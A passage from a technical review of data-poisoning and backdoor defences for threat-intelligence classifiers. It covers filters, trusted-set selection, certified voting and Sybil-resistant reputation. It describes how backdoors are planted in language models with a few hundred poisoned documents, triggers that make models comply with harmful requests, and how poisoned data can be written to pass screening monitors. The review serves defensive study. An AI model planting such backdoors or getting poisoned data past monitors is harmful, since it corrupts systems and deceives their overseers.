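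Steinhardt and colleagues intended their method for comparing defences at the design stage. Computing the limit requires clean data, which the operator of a live system presumably lacks.

### Filters for backdoors in text

Backdoors barely affect ordinary accuracy, so they need a different kind of filter. Removing a source and checking whether accuracy improves won't reveal a backdoor, because the defender has no test posts that contain the trigger.

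Early backdoors in text often used an odd word or phrase as the trigger, so a simple defence was to delete any word that fits its sentence badly. *ONION* (2021) is the best-known filter of this kind. In the same year, some of the same researchers published attacks that leave no odd word to delete. *Hidden Killer* uses a sentence structure as the trigger, and *Mind the Style of Text* uses a writing style. Deleting odd words would also be awkward in threat intelligence, because it could remove the names of new malware.

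Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked inside the classifier instead. A neural network turns each text into a series of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces a label. Two texts can get the same label for different reasons, and the activations should show this. Their procedure is:

1. Train the network on all the data, poison included.
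2. Record the last set of activations before the output for every training item.
3. Take the items with one label, compress their activations to about ten numbers each, and split them into two clusters.
4. Train a new network without one of the clusters and let it label the items in that cluster. If it mostly disagrees with their original label, treat the cluster as poison.

In the text experiment, the researchers added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to favourable film reviews and labelled them negative, so that these made up about a tenth of the negative class. The method separated the poisoned reviews perfectly, putting 479 in one cluster and the 4,798 legitimate reviews in the other. A new network trained without the smaller cluster labelled 95 per cent of that cluster's reviews positive. Words such as "good" and "fun" were also prominent in the smaller cluster, so anyone glancing at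 a summary of it would have seen that something was wrong.

The method needs no trusted set, which makes it attractive for OSINT. It also works better on activations than on raw data. On images of digits with a tenth of each class poisoned, clustering the activations was almost perfectly accurate, while clustering the pixels was only 59 per cent accurate.

However, the text experiment used one fixed phrase, and every poisoned review had the wrong label. If an attacker puts the trigger in posts that are truly harmless, the new network's predictions will match their labels and the fourth step will mark them as clean. Such a backdoor is harder to plant, because the classifier can learn to predict the label from the ordinary words and ignore the trigger. But if the attacker succeeds, the filter offers little protection.

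Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to get around activation clustering, though they called for further work. Four years later, *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) listed it among the filters that attackers can easily break, either by placing poisoned items close together or by designing them to evade detection. That is plausible, but one of the studies the paper cites, by Koh and colleagues, did not test activation clustering.

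### Picking out a clean subset

Many defences, including several that judge whole sources, compare new data with a trusted set. If all of an operator's data comes from the open internet, so does the trusted set. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested what happens when a small amount of poisoned data gets into the trusted set.

Contaminating the trusted images could drastically weaken a defence. One detector caught 99.95 per cent of poisoned images when it learned from 100 clean images, but only 3 per cent when one of those 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors had reduced the attack's success rate to 13 per cent, but the rate rose again to 82 per cent with 8 poisoned images among 1,000. A defence that trains a classifier to resist wrong labels held up better. Its accuracy fell from 91 to 82 per cent when a fifth of its trusted images were mislabelled, compared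 with 70 per cent with no defence.

A random sample is risky even when poison is rare. If 3 per cent of posts are poisoned, a random set of 120 has only about a 3 per cent chance of containing no poison. Even if someone checks the set and catches nine in ten poisoned posts, at least one remains in about 30 per cent of sets.

Choosing the items that look most normal can let in more poison than choosing at random. Zeng and colleagues repurposed five anomaly detectors to select items this way, and each did worse than chance against at least one attack. In one test, the 100 images that a detector ranked as most typical of a class were all poisoned, although only a tenth of the class was.

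People were not a reliable substitute. The researchers hired 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies to inspect sets of 1,000 images, a tenth of which were poisoned. The inspectors caught about 92 per cent of the mislabelled images, but missed more than 86 per cent of those with a subtle alteration and the right label, and rejected 9 per cent of the clean images. An analyst would have similar trouble spotting a correctly labelled post that somebody planted only to change how a classifier treats a product's name.

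Meta-Sift, Zeng and colleagues' method, relies on the idea that a model trained on clean data should do badly on poisoned data. It searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other, then keeps the items that belong most clearly to the first part. On one standard image collection, it selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under each of twelve attacks. A small selection is often enough, because a defence often needs a trusted set of less than 1 per cent of the data. Much larger selections included some poison.

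Nobody has shown that this works on threat posts, and the step that randomly rotates, crops and blurs images would need a replacement for text. The method's selectiveness could also be a problem. A model trained on honest posts would expect the thirty harmless posts planted about one product in the earlier example to be threats, so Meta-Sift might well exclude them. But it would tend to exclude honest complaints about the product's price for the same reason. A trusted set without any such posts would be of little use for judging later posts about that product.

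### When a filter misses some of the poison

A filter can remove most of the poisoned data without preventing most of the damage. Yang and colleagues studied targeted attacks on image classifiers and looked for the smallest group of poisoned images that could cause the error by themselves. When the classifier learned from scratch, that group made up only 8 per cent of the poisoned images. A filter could stop the attack by removing only that group, but it could also remove all the other poisoned images and leave the attack intact.

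Discarding the images with the highest loss removed mostly clean data and missed many of the harmful ones. Yang and colleagues had more success with a method that drops images whose influence on training is unlike that of any others. Koh and colleagues observed nearly the opposite pattern, with harmful items close together, so an operator can't count on either. The 8 per cent figure may also be too low for many current classifiers, because OSINT developers now commonly start from an existing language model. When the researchers retrained only the final layer of an existing network, about 90 per cent of the poisoned images mattered.

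For language models, the number of poisoned documents that get through may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

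The researchers also fine-tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests, and planted examples that made the models comply after a trigger. Here too, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. A filter that discards the strangest 5 per cent of the text would remove 13 billion of the model's 260 billion training tokens (words or parts of words) to eliminate about 420,000 poisoned ones. It might well catch these documents, because each contained hundreds of random tokens. Souly and colleagues used no filter, and a less conspicuous backdoor could require more documents.

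If 250 documents have to get through and a filter catches a fraction *r* of them, the attacker needs to plant

250 / (1 − *r*).

The attacker must publish 500 documents if the filter catches half of them, 2,500 if it catches 90 per cent and 25,000 if it catches 99 per cent. Improving a filter from 90 to 99 per cent thus multiplies the number of documents needed by ten. Collecting more honest data wouldn't change these numbers, and would make things worse if it also meant collecting from more places where the attacker can publish.

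This calculation assumes that the filter's misses are random. An attacker who can test texts against the filter, or against a good imitation of it, will plant only those that pass. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately one-sided stress test, harmful training data could pass a screening monitor similar to those the AI company Anthropic uses in production. A catch rate measured on poison not written to evade the filter is therefore likely to overstate how much of such an attacker's poison the filter would catch.

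Later training on clean data may weaken backdoors planted by poisoned text that the filter missed. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, it weakened one backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed in. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Clean data that activates poison

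Adding correctly labelled data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled digits from other classes. When they added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled about 10 per cent of them as 7. That figure rose to 60 per cent after they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, to the training data. Adding 9,000 more of the other digits instead lowered it to 6 per cent.

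In the poison, the patch and the digits from 0 to 4 always appeared together, so the classifier couldn't learn from these examples which of them predicted the label 7. Adding clean digits taught it that the patch did. The poison alone was enough to make the patch work on digits from 0 to 4, but the clean data made it work on kinds of digit that nobody had poisoned.

Something similar could happen with threat posts. An attacker could plant posts about one product that contain an unusual phrase, and get an analyst to mark them as irrelevant. Because some honest posts about the same product are real warnings, the classifier would learn that the phrase, rather than the product, makes a post irrelevant. It might then discard warnings about other products if they contain the phrase.

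Clarke and colleagues found a more extreme version in language models. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Training for as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

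They explain this with a simplified model, in which the share of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out is

1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*)).

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones, while *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poison in task and format. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to changing how it responds to the task and to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, the formula gives:

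| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 3% |

The last two rows assume a filter that catches 90 or 99 per cent of the 5,000 poisoned examples, leaving 500 or 50, and removes no clean ones. In this formula, catching more poison always helps, but catching 90 per cent does not make the backdoor negligible. The experimental results are broadly consistent with this, since the model began to learn the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones.

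The finding is more troubling for operators who test a new batch of data on its own before admitting it. A model trained only on the poisoned lists would have passed any test for German, and the backdoor would have appeared only after the operator mixed the lists with the rest of the training data. A trial should therefore combine the batch with plenty of the clean data it will join. Even then, the operator would need to test with the right trigger, which only the attacker knows.

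Clarke and colleagues used small models and poison they made themselves. In their experiments, clean data on unrelated subjects usually had a weaker effect or none. But OSINT training sets contain many posts about the same products in the same format, much like the clean data that had the strongest effect.

The researchers suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources. When they removed users' names from all the training prompts, the German backdoor disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they tried. SYNAPSE already strips links from tweets, and an operator could also strip signatures and account names. Product names would have to stay, though, and they can also serve as triggers.

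## What can be proved about learning from partly dishonest sources

An experiment shows how a defence did against the attacks that were tried, whereas a theorem can cover every attack of a given size, as long as its assumptions hold. Some theorems on poisoning limit how well any defence can do, and others give the amount of poison that a particular defence can withstand. Both kinds of result change a good deal when the learner knows which source each item came from.

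### One pooled dataset

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives a single stream of labelled items. Each item has a probability *a* of being corrupt, in which case the attacker chooses both its content and its label. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below

*a* / (1 − *a*),

however much data it has. With 10 per cent of the items corrupt the limit is 11 per cent, and with 20 per cent corrupt it is 25 per cent.

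The proof compares two situations that produce identical data. In a simplified version, an operator has 1,000 labelled posts, 100 of them written by an attacker. Of the 900 honest posts, 100 concern a new program called Alder. If Alder is malware, the honest posts about it are labelled "threat", and the attacker adds 100 similar posts labelled "harmless". If Alder is harmless, the honest posts are labelled "harmless" and the attacker's 100 are labelled "threat". Either way, the operator sees 100 Alder posts with each label and can only guess which label is correct. A wrong guess misclassifies 100 of every 900 honest posts, or 11 per cent. Ten times as much data would not help, because the operator would then see 1,000 Alder posts with each label.

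This is a worst case that requires a subject on which fakes are at least as numerous as honest posts, and an attacker who controls labels as well as text. Many datasets have no large group of items that can be disputed so easily. With the heaviest poisoning that Steinhardt and colleagues considered, the limit for the worst possible data would be 30 per cent, far above the limit they proved for digit images with an ideal filter. But an attacker who can choose the subject will look for one that few honest people write about, and the result there may be close to the worst case.

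Careless errors are much easier to deal with than deliberate ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, recall that many learning methods can reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random, given enough data and a flip rate below one half. A tired analyst's random mistakes roughly cancel out, but lies that all point the same way do not.

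A defence can roughly match this limit. Kearns and Li showed that, for many simple families of classifier, choosing the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels keeps the error below about 4*a*, given a large enough sample. If 10 per cent of the training data is corrupt, the best possible guarantee on the error is therefore between 11 and 40 per cent. Finding that classifier can take an impractical amount of computing, and researchers including Blanc and colleagues are still working out what faster methods can achieve.

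Learning from only one class tolerates far less corruption. One example is learning a rule that flags a post only if it contains every word on one list and none on another, with 3,000 possible words. If the learner sees only examples of threats and must succeed nearly every time, Kearns and Li's limit on the share of corrupt posts, for an error of 10 per cent, is 0.1/2,999, or about one in 30,000. An operator who stores confirmed alerts for retraining therefore has a good reason to keep the rejected posts too.

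### What knowing the source adds

Suppose the 1,000 posts come from 100 accounts, and the operator knows who posted what. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that the fixed limit then disappears if fewer than half the accounts are corrupt and all the honest ones draw their posts from the same distribution. With enough posts from each account, the error can get as close as one likes to the best possible.

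Their learner compares every pair of sources by discrepancy, the largest possible gap between a classifier's error rates on the two sources. Konstantinov and Lampert had used the same measure to compare each source with a trusted set. The learner accepts a source if that source is close to at least half of the others, and trains on all the data from accepted sources. It needs no checked examples, and the operator doesn't have to know how many sources are dishonest.

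The reasoning uses a quantity *s*(*n*), the largest gap to expect between a classifier's error rate on *n* honest items and its true error rate. It shrinks as *n* grows. With *m* items per source:

1. Every honest source gives error rates within *s*(*m*) of the truth, so any two honest sources are within 2*s*(*m*) of each other. The learner uses a threshold of about this size, and all the honest sources pass.
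2. A dishonest source can pass too. But since fewer than half the sources are dishonest, a source that is close to half of the others must be close to at least one honest source. Its error rates are then within 3*s*(*m*) of the truth.
3. Dishonest sources make up at most a share *a* of the trusted data, so they shift any classifier's measured error rate by at most 3*a* *s*(*m*).
4. Training compares classifiers with one another, and a shift can flatter a bad classifier while it penalises a good one, which doubles the effect.

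With *k* honest sources, the error exceeds that of the best classifier by at most

2*s*(*km*) + 6*a* *s*(*m*).

The term with *km* is the ordinary error from learning from a limited number of honest items. The term with *a* is the damage that dishonest sources can still do after passing the test. Those sources can lie only a little, because a source that lies a lot is too far from the honest ones to pass.

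None of this works if the operator merges the data first. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any learner that pools all the items and ignores their sources, there is some kind of data on which a fixed set of dishonest sources causes an error above *a*/(8(1 − *a*)) more than one time in twenty. If 20 per cent of sources are dishonest, that bound is about 3 per cent, however much data arrives. This holds even if the training method is designed to resist poison. An operator who sanitises the data using only the text therefore loses a guarantee that the account names could have provided. The operator can still strip the names from the text before training if they keep a separate record of who posted each item.

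### Many accounts with few posts

The two parts of the bound behave very differently on social media. The table assumes that *s*(*m*) = 1/√*m* and that 20 per cent of the sources are dishonest, and it leaves out constants and logarithms. The row with 80 sources roughly matches the dimensions of SYNAPSE's training set.

| Sources | Items per source | Total items | Limited honest data, 2*s*(*km*) | Dishonest sources, 6*a* *s*(*m*) |
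|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 46 | 3,680 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

If a fifth of accounts are dishonest and each account supplies ten posts, going from 100 accounts to 10,000 does not reduce the dishonest accounts' effect. Collecting the same 100,000 posts from only 100 accounts, 1,000 from each, cuts that effect to a tenth. An account with two odd posts out of ten may be dishonest, or it may be honest and have had an unusual week, and seeing thousands of other accounts doesn't settle which.

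Social media tends to supply the unfavourable combination of many accounts and few relevant posts from each. SYNAPSE's accounts averaged about nine labelled tweets a month, so collecting 1,000 from each would take nine years. Collecting for that long also conflicts with the proposal to retrain on only the last three months, and some of the accounts would change hands in that time. Telegram channels are more favourable. The 12 in the collection described earlier averaged about 12,000 messages each. If two of them were dishonest and somebody labelled all those messages, the second part of the bound would be about 0.01.

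Merging small accounts into larger "sources" puts a dishonest account in nearly every source. If a fifth of accounts are dishonest, for example, a random group of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. Adding honest accounts helps when the number of dishonest ones stays fixed. Twenty dishonest accounts among 10,000 would contribute only 0.004, so the benefit depends heavily on how easily the attacker can add accounts too.

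The table gives guaranteed upper limits on the error rather than forecasts of it. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that, for any learner, there is some kind of data on which the error exceeds *a*/(8*m*) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. With a fifth of the sources dishonest and ten items from each source, this lower limit is 0.25 per cent, while the guaranteed upper limit on error from dishonest sources is 38 per cent. The real worst case could be anywhere between the two. Adding more sources improves neither limit, so the advice to collect more items from each source applies to both.

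The guarantee is weaker for a realistic text classifier than in the table, because *s*(*m*) also grows with the complexity of the classifier. For a linear classifier, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. SYNAPSE's 3,000 features would multiply every entry by about 55 and push the total above 1 in all four rows. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. An operator would need far fewer features or far more posts to get a useful guarantee.

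The amount of computation required is a further obstacle, which the theory does not cover. Comparing every pair of accounts takes 3,160 comparisons for 80 accounts and about 50 million for 10,000, and each comparison may involve training a classifier.

### When honest sources differ

The assumption that all honest sources resemble one another is the hardest to accept for OSINT. A software company's account announces its own patches, a researcher writes about industrial controllers, and a news site covers major stories. A learner that trusts a source only if it resembles at least half of the others could reject the researcher, who may be the only one reporting a certain kind of flaw.

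*Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) assumes that honest sources all label correctly but may cover different subjects. It proves that a single dishonest source is then enough to rule out any guarantee for one shared classifier, even with unlimited data. In Qiao's example, only two sources cover a particular subject, and one labels every item about it positive while the other labels every item negative. The remaining sources are all honest but don't cover that subject, so the learner can only guess which of the two is honest. An OSINT system would face the same problem with an obscure product that only two accounts follow.

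Learning a separate classifier for each source remains possible. Qiao's method looks for one classifier that fits at least nine tenths of the sources, gives it to those for which it works, and repeats the search with the rest. Ignoring constants, the data needed is that for one source multiplied by

(number of dishonest sources) + ln(number of sources).

For 80 accounts with four liars this is about 8, compared with 80 if each account's classifier had to be trained alone. But the method searches through sets of sources, and the number of sets roughly doubles with each source added. Qiao conjectures that no fast method could achieve a similar reduction. Separate classifiers for each account are also awkward for a security team to use, because they guarantee good results on the honest accounts' posts without revealing which accounts are honest.

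*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) proved that an attacker can gain some advantage against any learner in this setting just by selecting which genuine, correctly labelled items to publish. The attacker picks one future post that they want the classifier to get wrong. Whenever one of their accounts is due to publish, they draw a genuine item and simulate how the rest of the collection and training might go. They tend to keep the item if the simulated classifier gets that post wrong, and otherwise they draw another.

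The attacker's guaranteed gain is modest and proportional to the share of sources they control. If the classifier would get the target post wrong for half of all possible honest training sets, then by the formula an attacker with 20 of 100 accounts can raise that share to about 52.5 per cent. If the classifier would almost never get the post wrong, the gain is close to zero. This is a minimum, and a real attacker who is also willing to lie may do much better. Because the guaranteed gain requires no lying, fact-checking every post can't remove the attacker's influence completely.

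An operator could group accounts by subject and compare each one only with its own group. This brings the data closer to the theory's assumptions, but it lowers the number of accounts an attacker needs. Sixteen dishonest accounts are only a fifth of 80, but three of them would be a majority in a group of five that covers a given product.

### When most of the data is bad

Once half the data is dishonest, no method can identify the right answer from the data alone, because the fakes can look just like honest data that supports a different answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right. If a quarter of the data is honest, the list needs roughly four entries. Fakes that resemble the honest data can't shift an answer far, and fakes that differ sharply form their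 own cluster, which adds a separate entry to the list.

To choose a candidate from the list, the operator then needs a trusted set, which can be very small. The number of checked items needed to choose among *m* candidates is proportional to log *m*, so going from four candidates to sixteen only doubles it.

The method works only if the honest data is reasonably tightly clustered. When it estimates an average, such as the class centres that some sanitisers rely on, the error is about σ/√*h*, where σ measures the spread of the honest items and *h* is their share of the data. The estimate can be off by about 2σ if a quarter of the data is honest, and by about 3σ if a tenth is. Threat posts vary a lot, so σ would be large. The results for classifiers also require a convex training problem, meaning one with no false optimum where training can get stuck. Support vector machines meet this condition,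 but neural networks generally don't.

Collecting more data may not reduce this error. According to *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025), the error in typical results of this kind depends on the honest share but not on the number of clean items. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) attributes the weakness to the lists, because earlier methods could produce only inaccurate ones, and aims to make them more accurate.

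A set that small may also miss the one subject on which the candidates differ. If posts about a product make up 1 per cent of the honest data, a random set of 50 has a 60 per cent chance of containing none. To be sure of including some, the operator would have to select them deliberately, and would therefore already have to suspect that the candidates differ on that product.

### Voting among separately trained models

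Levine and Feizi (2020) show in *Deep Partition Aggregation* how to guarantee individual predictions without assuming anything about the honest data. They split the training items into *k* parts using a fixed rule that depends only on the item itself, train one model on each part, and have the models vote on each prediction. Adding or removing one item affects only one part, and so changes at most one vote.

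Suppose 40 of 50 models call a post a threat and 10 call it harmless. An attacker has to change 15 votes to reach a tie, so adding or removing any 14 items cannot change the verdict. Editing an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one, possibly in a different part. The guarantee for a single prediction is called a certificate, and it cannot exceed *k*/2.

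The operator can calculate a certificate from data that is already poisoned. If no set of 14 changes to the training data would alter the current verdict, then removing 14 poisoned items would not alter it either, whichever items they are. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers posts that contain a backdoor trigger, assuming that the trigger can't fool the models without poisoned training data. A certificate doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

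Accuracy falls because each model learns from a fraction of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of items that can be added or removed with half the test images still provably classified correctly.

| Task | Parts | Items per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
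| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| Everyday objects | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Everyday objects | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Everyday objects | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |

Digits are so easy to classify that 20 training examples per model are almost enough. For everyday objects, splitting the training data into more parts reduced accuracy and robustness, because weak models disagree and leave only narrow majorities. Nine changes to a set of 50,000 images is also a very small attack.

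Levine and Feizi got much better results against an attacker who can only change labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and accuracy on everyday objects stayed at 89 per cent even when the data was split into 1,000 parts. This version would suit an operator worried about a dishonest annotator, but it has to trust the text, which the usual OSINT attacker writes.

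Later work has improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each item to train several models, in a pattern that still limits the item's influence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least *n* clean items to get a prediction right, a training set of *N* items can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If so, voting is already close to the best possible defence, provided each model learns from as few examples as any method can. A stronger defence would then require a classifier that needs less data.

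### Certificates for text

Language models suit this approach because they have already learned a lot before they see any of the operator's examples. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about a billion parameters on each part, to pick the right software tool for a request from among 150. The median certificate was 249 changed examples, out of a possible 250. The copies' combined vote was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning.

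An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds, because 500 models had to run one after another. Running them in parallel on enough processors would bring the time back down. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median certificate fell to 163.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning examples. The original model learned from an enormous body of public text, and anything an attacker planted in that text would carry over to all 500 copies.

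Voting can also protect against more poison than its guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of another dataset, far more than a vote of 20 models can certify against. In the case where the attack worked best on a single model, voting cut its success rate from 49 to 6 per cent. This may be partly because each model has to be poisoned separately. If that takes 250 documents, as Souly and colleagues found, an attacker facing 20 models has to get 250 into each of at least 11 parts of the data, or at least 2,750 in all.

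Another way of splitting the data protects against backdoors with short triggers, however many posts are poisoned. In *TextGuard*, Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) divide the words of each text into groups and train a separate classifier on each group. A two-word trigger can appear in at most two groups, so it can change at most two votes. Pei and colleagues present this as the first provable defence against backdoors in text classification. It offers little protection when the trigger is a writing style, because a style is spread over the whole text. Each classifier also has to judge a post from only some of its words.

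Researchers have tried to avoid the computation needed to run many models. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) describes a variant in which the separately trained models relabel the training data and a single new model is trained on the new labels. The new model runs as fast as an ordinary classifier, but the certificate no longer applies, because one planted post can again affect everything the model learns. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) calculates exactly what a given kind of poisoning could do to ordinary training. Such calculations can become very slow for larger problems, so voting is probably still more practical for a large text classifier.

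### Counting accounts instead of posts

A certificate against 14 posts gives little protection when one account can publish 14 posts in a morning. Levine and Feizi allow any fixed splitting rule that depends only on the item, and in OSINT the item can include the account name. If the rule uses only that name, everything an account publishes goes to the same model. An account then controls at most one vote, however much it posts, so the certificate is measured in accounts rather than posts.

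They tested the method only on images, but the proof also holds when posts are grouped by account. SYNAPSE's 80 accounts could be split into 20 groups of about four, giving each model about 185 tweets to train on. If 17 models call a post a threat and 3 call it harmless, no six dishonest accounts can change the verdict. Unlike the learner that compares sources in pairs, this method doesn't require honest accounts to resemble one another. A hijacked account counts only once, because its old and new posts go to the same model.

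Grouping by account makes the models less alike, though, which can reduce accuracy. If only two groups include an account that covers some obscure product, the other 18 models have to classify a warning about it from general vocabulary. The vote may well be 18 to 2 that the warning is harmless, and that wrong result would be certified against seven dishonest accounts.

The certificate also assumes a limit on how many accounts the attacker has. In the 17 to 3 vote, seven new accounts in seven different groups would be enough to force a tie if the operator followed them.

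## Fake accounts and bought reputations: models and measured costs

Voting, truth discovery and learners that work only if fewer than half their sources are corrupt all rely on counting accounts, so their strength depends on what it costs an attacker to make or buy one. For example, a vote of 17 to 3 that can withstand six dishonest accounts protects a classifier well if accounts are hard to get, but hardly at all if a seventh costs a few cents. Computer scientists have worked out what cheap accounts do to a reputation system, and more recent studies have measured what accounts cost.

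### One attacker, many accounts

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studied networks of computers that store files for one another. A user might keep copies of a file on three strangers' machines in case one fails or cheats. If the three strangers are really one person, the extra copies give no protection.

Without a central authority to say who is who, the only direct way to tell two strangers apart is to give them a task that one of them couldn't do alone. They might have to answer within a short time, store a large amount of data or solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

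- An attacker can pass for as many accounts as their resources allow. If their computers are ten times as powerful as the weakest honest user's, they can have ten accounts.
- The tester has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker passes the test under one name, frees the computer and passes it again under another.
- Letting accounts vouch for newcomers makes things worse. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accounts can vouch for as many more as they like.
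- Even honest vouchers have to run their tests at the same time as one another. If 80 honest accounts test newcomers whenever it suits them, and five vouchers are enough, an attacker with one ordinary computer can get in under 16 names.

If each dishonest person runs ten accounts and each honest person runs one, a defence that needs an honest majority of accounts fails once about one person in eleven is dishonest.

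An OSINT operator can't set puzzles for people who post on social media, so the operator relies on the platform's checks, usually a code sent to a phone number. Douceur warned those who depend on somebody else's identity checks that the other party may change them for unrelated reasons.

### Why newcomers have to wait

When accounts are easy to open, users can easily abandon one and start again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999 draft, published 2001) models strangers who repeatedly meet in pairs and can either cooperate or cheat. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players treat them badly for a while. If everyone trusted newcomers at once, a cheat could take the profit and return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation in a large group whose members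 sometimes make mistakes.

They also considered charging an entry fee, which lets newcomers be trusted but keeps out people who would gain little from joining. Another option is to give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace, but this again requires a central authority to check that nobody gets two.

In an OSINT system, scoring a source below a new account therefore has little effect. A source graded unreliable (E) under the Admiralty Code can return under another name as an unknown (F). If the system gives an F more weight than an E, bad sources have a reason to change names.

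### Why endorsements alone can't identify the fakes

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule for scoring accounts can resist Sybil attacks, which use fake accounts. The computer scientist Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged, so that only the pattern of endorsements, such as who follows or reposts whom, matters.

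Suppose 80 honest accounts endorse one another in some pattern, and an attacker opens 80 fake accounts that endorse one another in the same pattern. The two halves of the network are identical, so the rule must give the top fake account the same score as the top honest one. A rule that gives every account the same score avoids the problem but is useless.

Rules that start from an account the defender already trusts can do better. Suppose a security team trusts account A at 0.9, A trusts B at 0.8, and the rule multiplies the trust values along the best chain, giving B a score of 0.72. If B belongs to an attacker, B can endorse any number of fakes, but every chain from the team to those fakes runs through B, so none of them can score above 0.72 or raise B's score.

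This doesn't protect a classifier that adds up the scores. B can endorse 1,000 fakes at full strength, and each will score 0.72. If posts are weighted by their authors' scores, the fakes together have 1,000 times B's influence.

### Spreading a fixed amount of trust

EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, and TrustRank, a 2004 method for separating reputable web pages from spam, avoid this by dividing a fixed total. The operator first picks some trusted accounts or pages, called seeds, and shares a total trust of 1 among them. Each account then passes on most of its trust, say 85 per cent, split among the accounts it endorses, and the other 15 per cent goes back to the seeds. The program repeats this until the numbers settle, when

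trust of an account = 0.85 × (trust passed to it by others) + 0.15 × (its share of the seed trust).

Endorsements are records of satisfactory downloads in EigenTrust and links in TrustRank, on the theory that good pages rarely link to spam.

Suppose an honest account with trust 0.02 endorses ten accounts, one of which is the attacker's. That fake receives 0.85 × 0.02/10 = 0.0017. If it and a second fake endorse each other, trust circulates between them, raising the first one's score to 0.0061 and their combined score to 0.0113. With 1,000 fakes the total is still 0.0113, because the fakes can only pass around trust that came from outside.

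A second account more than triples the attacker's best score, but adding a thousandth does not raise it further. Neither method is strictly sybilproof, but both limit how much reputation fake accounts can hold. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) also aims to tolerate Sybil attacks rather than prevent them.

To get more trust, the attacker needs more endorsements from honest accounts. Ten endorsements like the one above would give the fakes roughly a tenth of all the trust in the system. People on social media repost strangers quite freely, and a repost shows only that somebody found a report interesting. An honest researcher whom nobody has endorsed yet scores zero, the same as an unendorsed fake.

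### Earning influence by being right

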